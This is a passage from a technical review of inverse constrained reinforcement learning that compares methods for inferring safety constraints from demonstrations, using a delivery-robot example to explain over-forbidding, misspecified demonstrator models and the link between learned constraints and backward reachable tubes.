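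The rival method failed only when Anwar and colleagues moved the learned constraints to other robots. There, neither it nor a simpler classifier broke the true constraint, but both earned less reward than an agent trained with no constraint. The unconstrained agent's score was already low, because the test ended an episode as soon as an agent broke the true constraint. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two methods had forbidden too much, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

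Multiplying the scores of separate steps can make this worse. If each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the trajectory scores only 0.37, and a single step at 0.05 caps any trajectory's score at 0.05. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that this makes agents too cautious, because one unfamiliar step gives the whole trajectory a low score and leaves the agent no reason to recover. Their method estimates the long-run value of each action instead of inferring an explicit constraint. It uses the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that do not. It also discourages value estimates in unfamiliar states from exceeding those of the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that has strayed can still improve its score by returning to familiar states.

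They tested the new method on four simulated tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task that people recorded using a keyboard. In a button-pressing task with a simulated car, the people earned an average reward of 14.1 with no safety cost, while an unconstrained agent earned 19.5 with a cost of 299. VICRL, an earlier method that learns a probability distribution over constraints, reduced the cost to 35, but its reward was −14.1. The new method had a higher reward than VICRL, −3.8, but also a higher cost, 70, and it still failed at the task. The cost also varied widely between runs. On a task whose only constraint was a boundary, VICRL came close to the human demonstrators, with a reward of 26.3 against their 24.3 and a cost of 5.5. Learned constraints therefore don't always forbid too much, but on the harder tasks none of the learning methods came close to matching both the people's reward and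 their safety.

### Soft constraints

All these methods try to infer hard constraints. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers soft constraints, such as an average of no more than 3 units of energy per trip. If constraints are soft, one garden trip in a long log doesn't prove that the garden is open.

Their method also alternates between updating a policy and updating a cost function. The learner finds the best policy under the current cost, adds it to a collection of earlier policies, and then raises the cost of that collection while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within a fixed budget. The learner gives less weight to trajectories that look like the demonstrator's, to avoid raising and lowering the cost of the same behaviour at once.

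Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned cost with the true cost in four small environments. Their method's mean squared error ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, against 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The error includes both false and missed constraints, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from forbidding less. The idealised version of Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm reaches the demonstrator's policy by making every other policy infeasible, so a soft budget does not by itself prevent the algorithm from forbidding too much.

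### Limiting the candidates and charging for size

If the learner can choose only from a short list of plausible constraints, it can't forbid everything. Scobee and Sastry suggest using knowledge of the system to draw up this list, and cite earlier work that calculated a family of likely unsafe regions for a robot. If the list had included "no gardens" and "no roads" but nothing about towpaths, the robot's learner could not have forbidden the towpath.

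Two experiments show how much it can help to restrict the form of the constraint. Kim and colleagues limited the learner for a simulated four-legged robot to linear functions of speed or position, and it recovered both a speed limit and a boundary line from demonstrations of a single task. Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a wall at an unknown position and gave their learner one demonstration. For a simulated running robot with a wall at −3, the estimate was −2.98. For a four-legged robot with a wall in the same place, it was −2.05, which wrongly ruled out almost one unit of free space. An earlier method, ICSDICE, used the same form of constraint and additional recordings, but estimated −1.23 for the first robot, which forbids too much, and −3.99 for the second, which forbids too little. Even with only one number to learn, the result depends on the method and on how close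 the demonstration is to optimal.

A library also has to contain the correct rule. If the owner's real rule is to stay off wet grass and the library has only "no gardens", the learner will keep the robot out of gardens on dry days too.

The learner can also consider any combination of constraints but subtract a fixed amount from the logarithm of the likelihood for each one. In the robot's log of ten trips, forbidding the garden raises that logarithm by 18.6, forbidding the towpath raises it by another 3.1, and forbidding staying at home by 0.003. With a deduction of 5 per constraint, the learner forbids only the garden. It would do the same after three trips, when the gains are 5.6 for the garden and 0.9 for the towpath. After thirty trips, all by road, the gain from forbidding the towpath would be 9.4, so the learner would forbid the towpath too. The evidence would be strong, provided that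 the model of the demonstrator was right. Unlike a threshold on the KL divergence, a fixed deduction requires more evidence per trip from a short log than from a long one.

Scobee and Sastry considered a charge of this kind but rejected it because there were too many combinations to compare. The regulariser in the neural version is a similar charge that a learner can apply during training. Either charge makes the learner prefer fewer constraints but adds no evidence. If the towpath were forbidden too, a log of ten road trips would look the same, and a learner with a charge of 5 would miss a real constraint.

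### Demonstrations of several tasks

Demonstrations of another job add evidence. Suppose a parcel for a canal boat earns 9 by towpath and 4 by road. If the demonstrator carries this parcel along the towpath even once, the towpath is no longer a candidate for the penalty.

Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea that treats constraint inference as a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a constraint that penalises that policy as much as possible relative to the demonstrator. With a single task, the second player gains by forbidding every state the demonstrator did not visit, because a policy with a bonus for randomness occasionally visits every reachable state. The result is still acceptable on that task because the demonstrator's policy remains permitted, so the learned policy gets at least as much reward, and Kim and colleagues prove that its extra violations shrink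 as training continues. The proof doesn't cover a new task, where the false constraints may block the best policy that the true constraints allow.

With several tasks, each task has its own policy, but all tasks share a single constraint. The learner is given the reward for each task and assumes that the dynamics and the true constraint are the same across tasks. It considers only constraints that every demonstrator obeys and uses the combined data to choose between them.

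Recovering the true constraint exactly requires highly varied demonstrations. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with one optimal demonstrator for each combination of state and action, if every demonstrator reaches the limit the constraint sets and no demonstrator's behaviour is a mixture of the others'. A grid with 100 positions and four actions would need 400 demonstrators. Far fewer are needed to perform well on average on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks required for this grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of tasks.

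They tested the method with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty of 1 for every step inside one, and the demonstrators avoided the walls. Each of the ten tasks started at one of two places on the left and ended at a different cell on the right. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. A network trained on all ten recovered most of the maze, and policies trained with it matched the demonstrators in reward and violations.

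Kim and colleagues tried combining ten separately learned constraints by averaging them and by taking the highest value in each cell. Neither worked, as the canal example would suggest. If only one task in ten uses the towpath, nine of the ten separate learners may close it, and averaging their constraints will then close it too. Taking the highest value closes any path that at least one learner has closed. A learner trained on the combined data leaves the towpath open because the data include someone using it.

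This is strong evidence that variety matters, although it comes from one maze and three repetitions of the experiment. The inference also depends on the constraint being the same in every task. If the boat's parcel came with special permission to use the towpath, the learner would wrongly conclude that the towpath was open to everyone.

### Stating a level of confidence

A learner with few demonstrations could at least report how uncertain its constraint is. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

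For each trajectory, the learner keeps a distribution over the probability that the trajectory is safe. Earlier methods used the average of such a distribution, but this one uses a low value that the true probability exceeds with a chosen level of confidence. As a simplified example, suppose the learner starts with a uniform distribution and counts each similar demonstration as one safe observation. At 90% confidence, the trajectory's score is 0.32 after one demonstration, 0.79 after nine and 0.98 after ninety-nine, so the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates.

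The guarantee protects against forbidding too little. Forbidding everything would satisfy it, so a higher confidence level makes over-forbidding worse. Subramanian and colleagues measured this trade-off with 150 demonstrations for a simulated walking robot. As they raised the confidence from 30% to 90%, both violations and reward fell. When they kept the confidence at 80% and used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, violations ended below 20% each time, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

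Subramanian and colleagues use this pattern to decide when to collect more data. The user sets a minimum reward, and the learner requests more demonstrations if the best policy under the inferred constraint falls short. A constraint that allowed the robot only to stay at home would be easy to spot because the reward would be 0. But the reward can also be low because the real constraint rules out policies with higher rewards, and then more demonstrations will not raise it. The paper reports violations and rewards but does not count false constraints, so the rise in reward is only indirect evidence that the learner forbade less.

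### Asking for the most useful demonstration

New demonstrations help most when they cover places where the learner's estimate of the constraint is uncertain. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses where each new demonstration should start and end. The learner represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point.

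Demonstrators who take the shortest safe path reveal the edge of an obstacle where their path touches it. The learner therefore samples several possible constraints from its model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then picks start and end points on either side of that point, so that a short path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The boundary could bulge outwards or inwards, so the learner tries one pair of start and end points for each case.

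Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing start and end points at random. In three simulations of a wheeled robot, the learner correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 sampled points as safe or unsafe, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% with random requests. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the error rate was 0.8%, compared with 5.8% with random requests. These figures don't separate safe points marked as unsafe from unsafe points marked as safe. Maps of the errors show fewer of both kinds than with random requests, mainly near the edges of obstacles.

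For the delivery robot, this would mean asking the owner to deliver something to an address on the canal. An owner can easily agree to that, but asking a driver to start a demonstration from an arbitrary position at motorway speed is harder. The method also assumes that the demonstrator's path is close to the best available one. Otherwise, a bend in the path might have nothing to do with an obstacle.

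### Forbidding only what would have paid

A learner that can't request more demonstrations can still check whether each option the demonstrator didn't take would have earned more reward. The garden earns 2 more than the road, so reward alone doesn't explain why the demonstrator avoided it. Reward does explain why the demonstrator avoided the towpath, which earns 1 less than the road.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, applies this test to short stretches of behaviour. They first learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. They then make small random changes to the actions in a stretch of a demonstration and use the model to predict what would have happened. They add to each predicted reward an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends, since a change could raise the reward at first but leave the agent in a worse position. If the altered stretch has a higher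 total than the original, the learner treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

The reasoning is exact when the demonstrator is optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are correct. If the altered stretch earns more reward than the demonstrated one, it must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. But it need not break the constraint at every step. The training rule raises the average penalty over the whole stretch, so safe steps leading to a violation can also be penalised. The test also can't detect a constraint on behaviour that earns less reward than the demonstration. If the towpath were forbidden too, the learner would miss that constraint, and the robot might use the towpath when the road flooded.

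In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the inferred unsafe region overlapped the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also needs recordings that may include violations. Every method had to mark 15% of the maze as unsafe, so the scores measure how well each method placed its constraints, but not how much it would have marked without that requirement. With the total fixed, better placement means fewer false constraints. If the real obstacles also covered 15% of a maze, a score of 0.707 would mean that about 17% of the marked area was actually free, and 0.425 would mean about 40%.

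Using the inferred maps to find routes cut the share of time a planner spent in unsafe places from 20% to 8.5% in one maze and from 20.9% to 9.3% in another. The planner still reached the goal about as often, with 17.7 successes out of 20 in the first maze, down from 18.3, and 18.7 in the second, up from 17.3. The maps therefore did not improve safety by closing off the routes to the goal.

On five tasks with more complex simulated robots, violations were between 35% and 97% lower than with ICSDICE. Rewards rose on two of the tasks but fell on the others. One four-legged robot went from 87.5 unsafe steps per 1,000 to 2.8, while its reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Part of that fall may be unavoidable when obeying the real constraint, which ICSDICE's policy often broke, and part may come from false constraints. Separating the two would require knowing the reward of the best policy that obeys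 the real constraint.

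## Checking the assumptions about the demonstrator

How strongly a log of road trips supports the conclusion that the garden is forbidden depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. Suppose the log has five trips, all by road, and the only options were the garden, worth 10, and the road, worth 8. With β = 1, a demonstrator who was free to use the garden would take the road with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, so five road trips would have a probability of about 1 in 41,500. If the garden is forbidden, all five trips are certain to be by road, so the odds of "garden forbidden" over "no constraint" are about 41,500 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 54 to 1.

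These odds compare a prohibition with only one alternative. The demonstrator might instead be allowed to use the garden but dislike mud enough to subtract 3 points per trip. The garden is then worth 7 to them, they take the road 73% of the time, and the odds of prohibition over dislike are only about 4.8 to 1. If a dislike of mud were five times as common as a garden ban beforehand, the two explanations would be about equally probable after the five trips.

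| Explanation | Chance of five road trips | Chance of taking the road if the garden pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Garden open, β = 1 | 1 in 41,500 | 0.0006% |
| Garden open, β = 0.1 | 1 in 54 | 23% |
| Garden open, β = 1, dislikes mud by 3 | 21% | 0.01% |
| Garden open, β = 1, chose once and repeats it from habit | 12% | 100% |
| Garden open, never noticed the gate | 100% | 100% |
| Garden forbidden | 100% | 100% |

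On the original job, the robot should take the road whether the demonstrator dislikes mud or obeys a ban. If the reward for the short route is later 20, a demonstrator who dislikes mud would take it, because it is still worth 17 to them. A robot that has learned a prohibition would keep taking the road for a reward of 8, a task loss of 12.

Watching more trips on the original job is a slow way to tell a ban from dislike. Each road trip multiplies the odds of a ban over dislike by 1.37, so it takes 15 trips to reach 100 to 1. A single road trip when the garden is worth 20 would multiply the odds by about 8,100, but it still would not distinguish a ban from a habit or an unnoticed gate.

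### A wrong task reward and systematic mistakes

Constraint inference assumes the task reward is known, so an error in the reward causes an error in the inferred penalty. Suppose the road has a view worth 4 points to the demonstrator, but the task reward omits it. The demonstrator then behaves as if the garden carried a penalty of 4, so the learner infers that penalty. If the road closes, the robot scores the garden at 6 and takes the canal towpath, which scores 7, whereas the demonstrator would have gone through the garden, which is worth 10.

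A wrong β changes the strength of the evidence, as the first two rows of the table show. The Boltzmann model also assumes that mistakes are random and that every trip is a new choice. If the demonstrator chose the road once and then repeated it out of habit, the five trips amount to one choice, and the odds of prohibition over no constraint are about 8.4 to 1 rather than 41,500 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that repeated suboptimal actions mislead a learner that assumes noisy rationality. A longer log makes this worse because each repetition increases the learner's confidence.

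### Options the demonstrator did not have

The learner also has to assume what the demonstrator could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the same way, if the delivery demonstrator never noticed the garden gate, trips by road are not evidence of a ban, however many there are.

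Freedman and colleagues tested the effect in four simulated grids containing lava. A demonstrator picked the best path from one set, and the learner interpreted that choice as if it came from another. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the right set. Median regret was zero for every type of error, so the mistake often did no harm. When both sets contained the best path, average regret was 0.04 if the learner's set was too small and −0.04 if it was too large. These figures are equal and opposite because swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret.

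The errors were far larger when the learner's set of paths included a better path that the demonstrator didn't have and also lacked some of the demonstrator's own paths. Average regret was 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7. In one example, the demonstrator had only two paths, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner compared that path with alternatives that were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the demonstrator wanted to spend a long time walking through lava.

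Freedman and colleagues suggest making the learner's set of options large, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. That advice is riskier for constraint inference, because any high-reward option the learner wrongly adds looks like one the demonstrator refused, and the learner may infer a false constraint against it. A designer who adds the garden to the set needs some evidence that the demonstrator knew about the gate.

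### Features the learner does not have

A learner can explain behaviour only in terms of the features it has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it changes its objective in a way she did not intend.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show how a robot can learn the wrong preference from a person's corrections. In one example, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the only feature the robot could adjust was the cup's distance from the table. The robot interpreted the pushes as a preference about that distance, and its path began to oscillate.

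Demonstrations can cause the same error. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The learner had features for smooth movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person. From one starting position, some people's paths also kept clear of the laptop, and from one of these paths the learner inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered. A robot penalized for being near the laptop would avoid it wherever it was, and might carry coffee over someone's lap to do so.

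### Demonstrators with different aims

Many logs combine several people's behaviour, and a learner that treats them as one person can underestimate the evidence for a rule they all obey. Suppose one person earns 8 by road and 7 by towpath, another earns 7 by road and 8 by towpath, and both would earn 10 through the garden if it were open. The first makes five road trips and the second makes five towpath trips. If the learner knows who made each trip and β = 1, the odds that the garden is forbidden are about 116 million to 1. If it instead applies the first person's reward to all ten trips and estimates β from them, the demonstrator appears to choose the route worth 7 as often as the route worth 8. The best fit is then β = 0, which means choosing routes at random, and the odds fall to about 58 to 1.

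The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to prevent this by sorting demonstrators into types. In one test, ten trips came from a demonstrator who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade some tiles that neither had visited, which is a milder form of forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations.

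On a small grid, the method's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that take the task reward as known. Separating the types explains little of this improvement. Over 50 sets of demonstrations from two types, the error was 0.023 when the method allowed for two types and 0.027 when it allowed for one, and the error varied between sets by more than this difference. Allowing for two types made a log of 20 trips only about 1.9 times as probable, and a model with more adjustable weights should fit somewhat better anyway. The user also has to choose the number of types in advance.

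### Which errors a learner can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator still lead to a usable reward. The demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour by a different rule from the one the learner assumes. The learner's model is robust to this error if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

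| Model of the demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

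The Boltzmann model therefore works much better for careless demonstrators than for habitual ones. A careless demonstrator still takes the best route more often than any other. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to a demonstrator who always takes the road out of habit when another route is better.

Tolerating a wrong β also helps less when the learner infers only a penalty. In the earlier example, a learner that assumed β = 0.5 instead of 1 inferred a penalty of 4 on the garden instead of 3. It still ranked the two routes correctly on that job. But if the reward on another job, before the penalty, is 11.5 through the garden and 8 by road, the robot would take the road even though the demonstrator would usually choose the garden.

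None of the three models is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. In one version of the delivery job, the robot gets a reward of 12 on arrival and −1 per step. For a demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the unpenalized return is 3.6 higher through the garden than by the road, so a demonstrator who uses the garden on 27% of trips must have a penalty of about 4.6. A learner that assumes γ = 1 infers a penalty of 3. That is too small to offset the garden's advantage when γ = 0.9, so the robot goes through the garden.

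The theorem counts any difference in the optimal policies as a failure, even if the error that causes it is small. If the true γ is 0.99, the demonstrator's penalty is about 3.2, and a robot with a penalty of 3 still takes the road. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest measuring the distance between rewards instead, and note that their results assume unlimited data.

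*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the reward parameters a learner infers using its own model of the demonstrator with those it would infer using the correct model. It first shows that, when actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred parameters can exceed half its largest possible value even if the learner's model is arbitrarily close to the demonstrator in every state.

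The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only around the exact actions in the log. For example, a driver with one particular preference might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to steer at precisely the recorded angle. If the range of affected angles is narrow enough, this hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour. The recorded angle is then overwhelming evidence for that preference, but the learner's model doesn't account for it. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

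Their second result rules out these spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL

where θ̃ are the parameters inferred with the learner's model, θ* are those inferred with the correct model, and KL is the divergence between the two models, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

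For the robot, with a single penalty on the garden and β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the penalties the learner considers, where p is the chance of a garden trip. If the penalty is between 1 and 3, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error in the penalty to about 0.3. If the penalty can be as high as 8, p can be as low as 0.25%, and the same divergence allows an error of about 2.8. The guarantee is therefore weakest for demonstrators who almost never break a rule, the people a designer would usually choose to learn safety limits from.

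Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. In all these tests, the reward error shrank as the learner's model approached the demonstrator's real behaviour. But for the human players, the improved models were mixtures of near-optimal play and a policy trained to imitate the same players, so every change moved the model directly towards their real behaviour. The only unknown in the reward was also a single number, the position of the landing pad. The results are encouraging evidence that a better model of the demonstrator helps, but they don't show how a designer would find one.

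### Can behaviour reveal both preferences and biases?

A learner could try to infer the demonstrator's mistakes and reward function together, instead of assuming a model of the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy, so even a complete record of behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

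More varied demonstrations can reduce the usual ambiguity about a rational demonstrator's penalty, but they may not help here, because a person who never notices the gate and a person who isn't allowed to use it will both take the road on every job.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They point to three explanations that are almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself:

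- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person gets a reward for doing whatever they do, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person loses reward for doing whatever they do, and always makes the worst available choice.

Any other explanation also has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these. Reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length. A person who wants to protect the lawn and plans well is about as simple to describe as one who wants to ruin it and always picks the worst way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an account we would find reasonable is longer than all of these, arguing that it has to specify the size of each bias.

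One objection is that the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, simplicity could not separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, because a "law" could list everything that ever happens. Defenders of the argument can accept this and reply that simplicity is still enough for prediction. But a robot that has to act on the penalty needs to do more than predict the demonstrator. If it treats a fixed routine as a preference, it will copy the routine even when the demonstrator would be glad to see it broken.

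Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Constraint inference makes strong normative assumptions by treating the task reward as known and the demonstrator as noisily rational. The odds of 41,500 to 1 are correct under those assumptions, but observing more road trips can't confirm that the assumptions are true.

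Another approach is to study the mistakes a person makes on tasks where their reward is known, then use those mistakes to interpret their behaviour on tasks where it isn't. This assumes that the mistakes carry over between tasks. Skalse and Abate report in their longer 2024 paper that Shah and colleagues, in a 2019 study, learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

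### Checks on the fitted model

Designers can still look for signs that the assumptions are wrong, for example by fitting the penalty to some of the demonstrations and checking how well it predicts the rest. Holding back two of the five road trips would be a poor test, because a prohibition would predict them perfectly even if the demonstrator wasn't following one. Holding back a whole job with different rewards is a better test. If the garden's reward is 20, a demonstrator who only dislikes mud will almost certainly make a garden trip, which a prohibition would rule out.

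The designer also needs to compare the penalty with other specific explanations, including an omitted reward, a habit and an option that the demonstrator overlooked. A more complex explanation will usually fit the original trips better, so the designer should prefer it only if it also predicts the held-back trips better. If the remaining explanations lead to the same action on every job the robot will face, the designer doesn't need to choose between them. Otherwise, asking the demonstrator whether they knew about the gate may be more informative than recording another hundred trips.

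Sometimes no explanation fits the demonstration. The clearest case is a demonstration that the learner considered impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot respond by returning to a safe default behaviour. Bobu and colleagues extend this to demonstrations that are merely improbable. Their learner estimates β separately for every combination of feature weights it considers, and it fixes the overall size of the weights so that the estimates are comparable. If every estimate is low, the demonstrator was probably responding to something the learner can't represent, and the robot can stop and ask.

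For pushes, they use a faster estimate:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how heavily effort is penalised. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and the model's only feature is distance from the table. A push of 4 downwards and 1 sideways gives β = 1. With 3 sideways, β falls to 0.11, because more of the push has no effect on that distance. The robot learns less from a push when β is low. In a study with 12 people, learning less from these pushes reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature. The robot still didn't learn what the person wanted, but it avoided learning something false. When the robot had the feature, the method made no significant difference.

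The check worked less well on the demonstrations with the coffee cup. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, which was a feature the learner had, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right explanation. When people kept it away from their bodies, β was low for every explanation unless their path also avoided the laptop, in which case β was high for the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as learners are given more possible explanations.

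The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose that in a ten-day log, the demonstrator took the road on five days and stayed at home on the other five because it was raining. If the learner has no feature for rain and considers only penalties on the garden, the best β is about 0.1 or less whatever the penalty, which is a useful warning. If it can also penalise being outdoors, a penalty of 8 makes the road and staying at home equally good, so β = 1 fits the even split perfectly well. The warning disappears, and the robot will leave a small parcel, worth 4 by road, at home in any weather.

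## Penalties that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

A machine moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 m/s, a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m, and a cart that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m. Suppose someone demonstrates deliveries with the weak-braked cart on a path that ends at a pond, and the only rule is to stay out of the water. A careful driver never drives at 2 m/s within 2 m of the pond, because the cart could not stop in time. Driving that fast there would save time, but the driver never does it, so the learner infers that it is forbidden. The strong-braked cart could safely travel at 2 m/s until it was 0.5 m from the pond.

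The driver in this example makes no mistakes, and the learner has the right task reward. The inferred penalty is still wrong for the strong-braked cart, because it combines the owner's rule with the limits of the demonstrator's brakes. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint inference in general combines the rule with the limits of the demonstrator's abilities.

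### Failure and inevitable failure

Their proof uses two sets of states from control theory. The *failure set* contains the states in which the machine has already broken the true constraint, such as being in the pond. The *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which the machine cannot avoid breaking it. The failure set depends only on where the water is, but the tube also depends on the machine. A state includes speed as well as position. At 1.5 m from the pond, the weak-braked cart is in its tube at 2 m/s but not at 1 m/s, since at 1 m/s it needs only 0.5 m to stop.

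The standard way to compute the tube is to give each state a value V, the closest the machine will come to failure if it does its best to stay away and any disturbance, such as wind, does its worst. The tube is the set of states where V is negative. For a cart at distance d from the pond with no disturbance,

V = d − v²/2a

At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, V is −0.5 for the weak-braked cart and 1 for the strong-braked one. Disturbances make the tube larger. If a slope can reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 4 m for the weak-braked cart and about 0.57 m for the strong-braked one.

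For a single machine, a rule against entering the failure set permits the same policies as a rule against entering the tube, so the two rules have the same optimal policies. A policy that never enters the tube never fails, because the tube includes the failure set, and a policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because failure is inevitable from inside it. Safe demonstrations on one machine therefore can't show which set the demonstrator was avoiding. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the same machine, and knowing the tube can speed up training by ruling out early the policies that are bound to fail.

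Qadri and colleagues then show which set the learner ends up with. The demonstrator maximises the task reward plus a bonus for randomness, subject to the true constraint. The learner trains a policy with the same objective and no constraint, then fits a classifier to tell its own states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

ĉ(s) = ln(share of the learner's time in s / share of the demonstrator's time in s)

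If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the demonstrator spends 1%, the score is 0.69. The score is infinite if the demonstrator never enters the state, even if the learner rarely does. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so every state in the tube gets an infinite score after one round of training.

The forbidden region is exactly the tube only if the demonstrator also visits every safe state. The bonus for randomness guarantees this in theory, but real demonstrators miss some safe states. A driver who always starts braking 3 m from the pond is never doing 2 m/s within 3 m of it, so the learner forbids an extra metre that even the weak-braked cart could use. The inferred region is then the tube plus the safe states the demonstrator didn't visit, which is the over-forbidding described earlier. Demonstrations of several tasks make this easier, since no single task has to cover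 every safe state as long as all of them together do.

### A test with a simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the less agile car, both limits are 0.7.

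These limits determine whether a car can avoid the obstacle by reversing. If the agile car is heading straight for the obstacle along one axis and the disturbance pushes it the same way, it can still back away at 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.3. In the same situation, the less agile car keeps moving towards the obstacle at 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5, so it has to start turning early enough to miss it.

The experimenters trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was and recorded about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They used Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to infer a constraint for each car, and separately computed each car's tube on a grid of 8 million states. The inferred regions resembled the computed tubes. The agile car's region was close to the obstacle itself, and the less agile car's was larger.

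The paper also gives classification scores averaged over three random seeds. It attributes the errors to limited task coverage, because training a policy for every extra task took a lot of computation. These scores are weaker evidence than the maps because, according to their caption, they compare the inferred region with the obstacle rather than the tube. The experiment also uses only one simple car, so most of the support for the result comes from the proof.

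Many earlier experiments in constraint inference used agile machines, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this gave the impression that learners recover the failure set. Liu and colleagues argue that a constraint rules out the forbidden state whatever the new dynamics are. This is true of the failure set, but the argument is limited because a learner may have recovered the tube instead.

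### Moving the constraint to another machine

When a different machine uses the inferred constraint, the result depends on whether that machine is more or less agile than the demonstrator. In the table, the demonstrator visited every safe state, and both machines approach the pond at 2 m/s.

| Demonstrator's braking | Robot's braking | Distance the constraint forbids | Distance the robot needs | Effect |
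|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2 m | Harmless |
| 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m | 2 m | Harmless |
| 1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 2 m | 0.5 m | Over-cautious, or infeasible |

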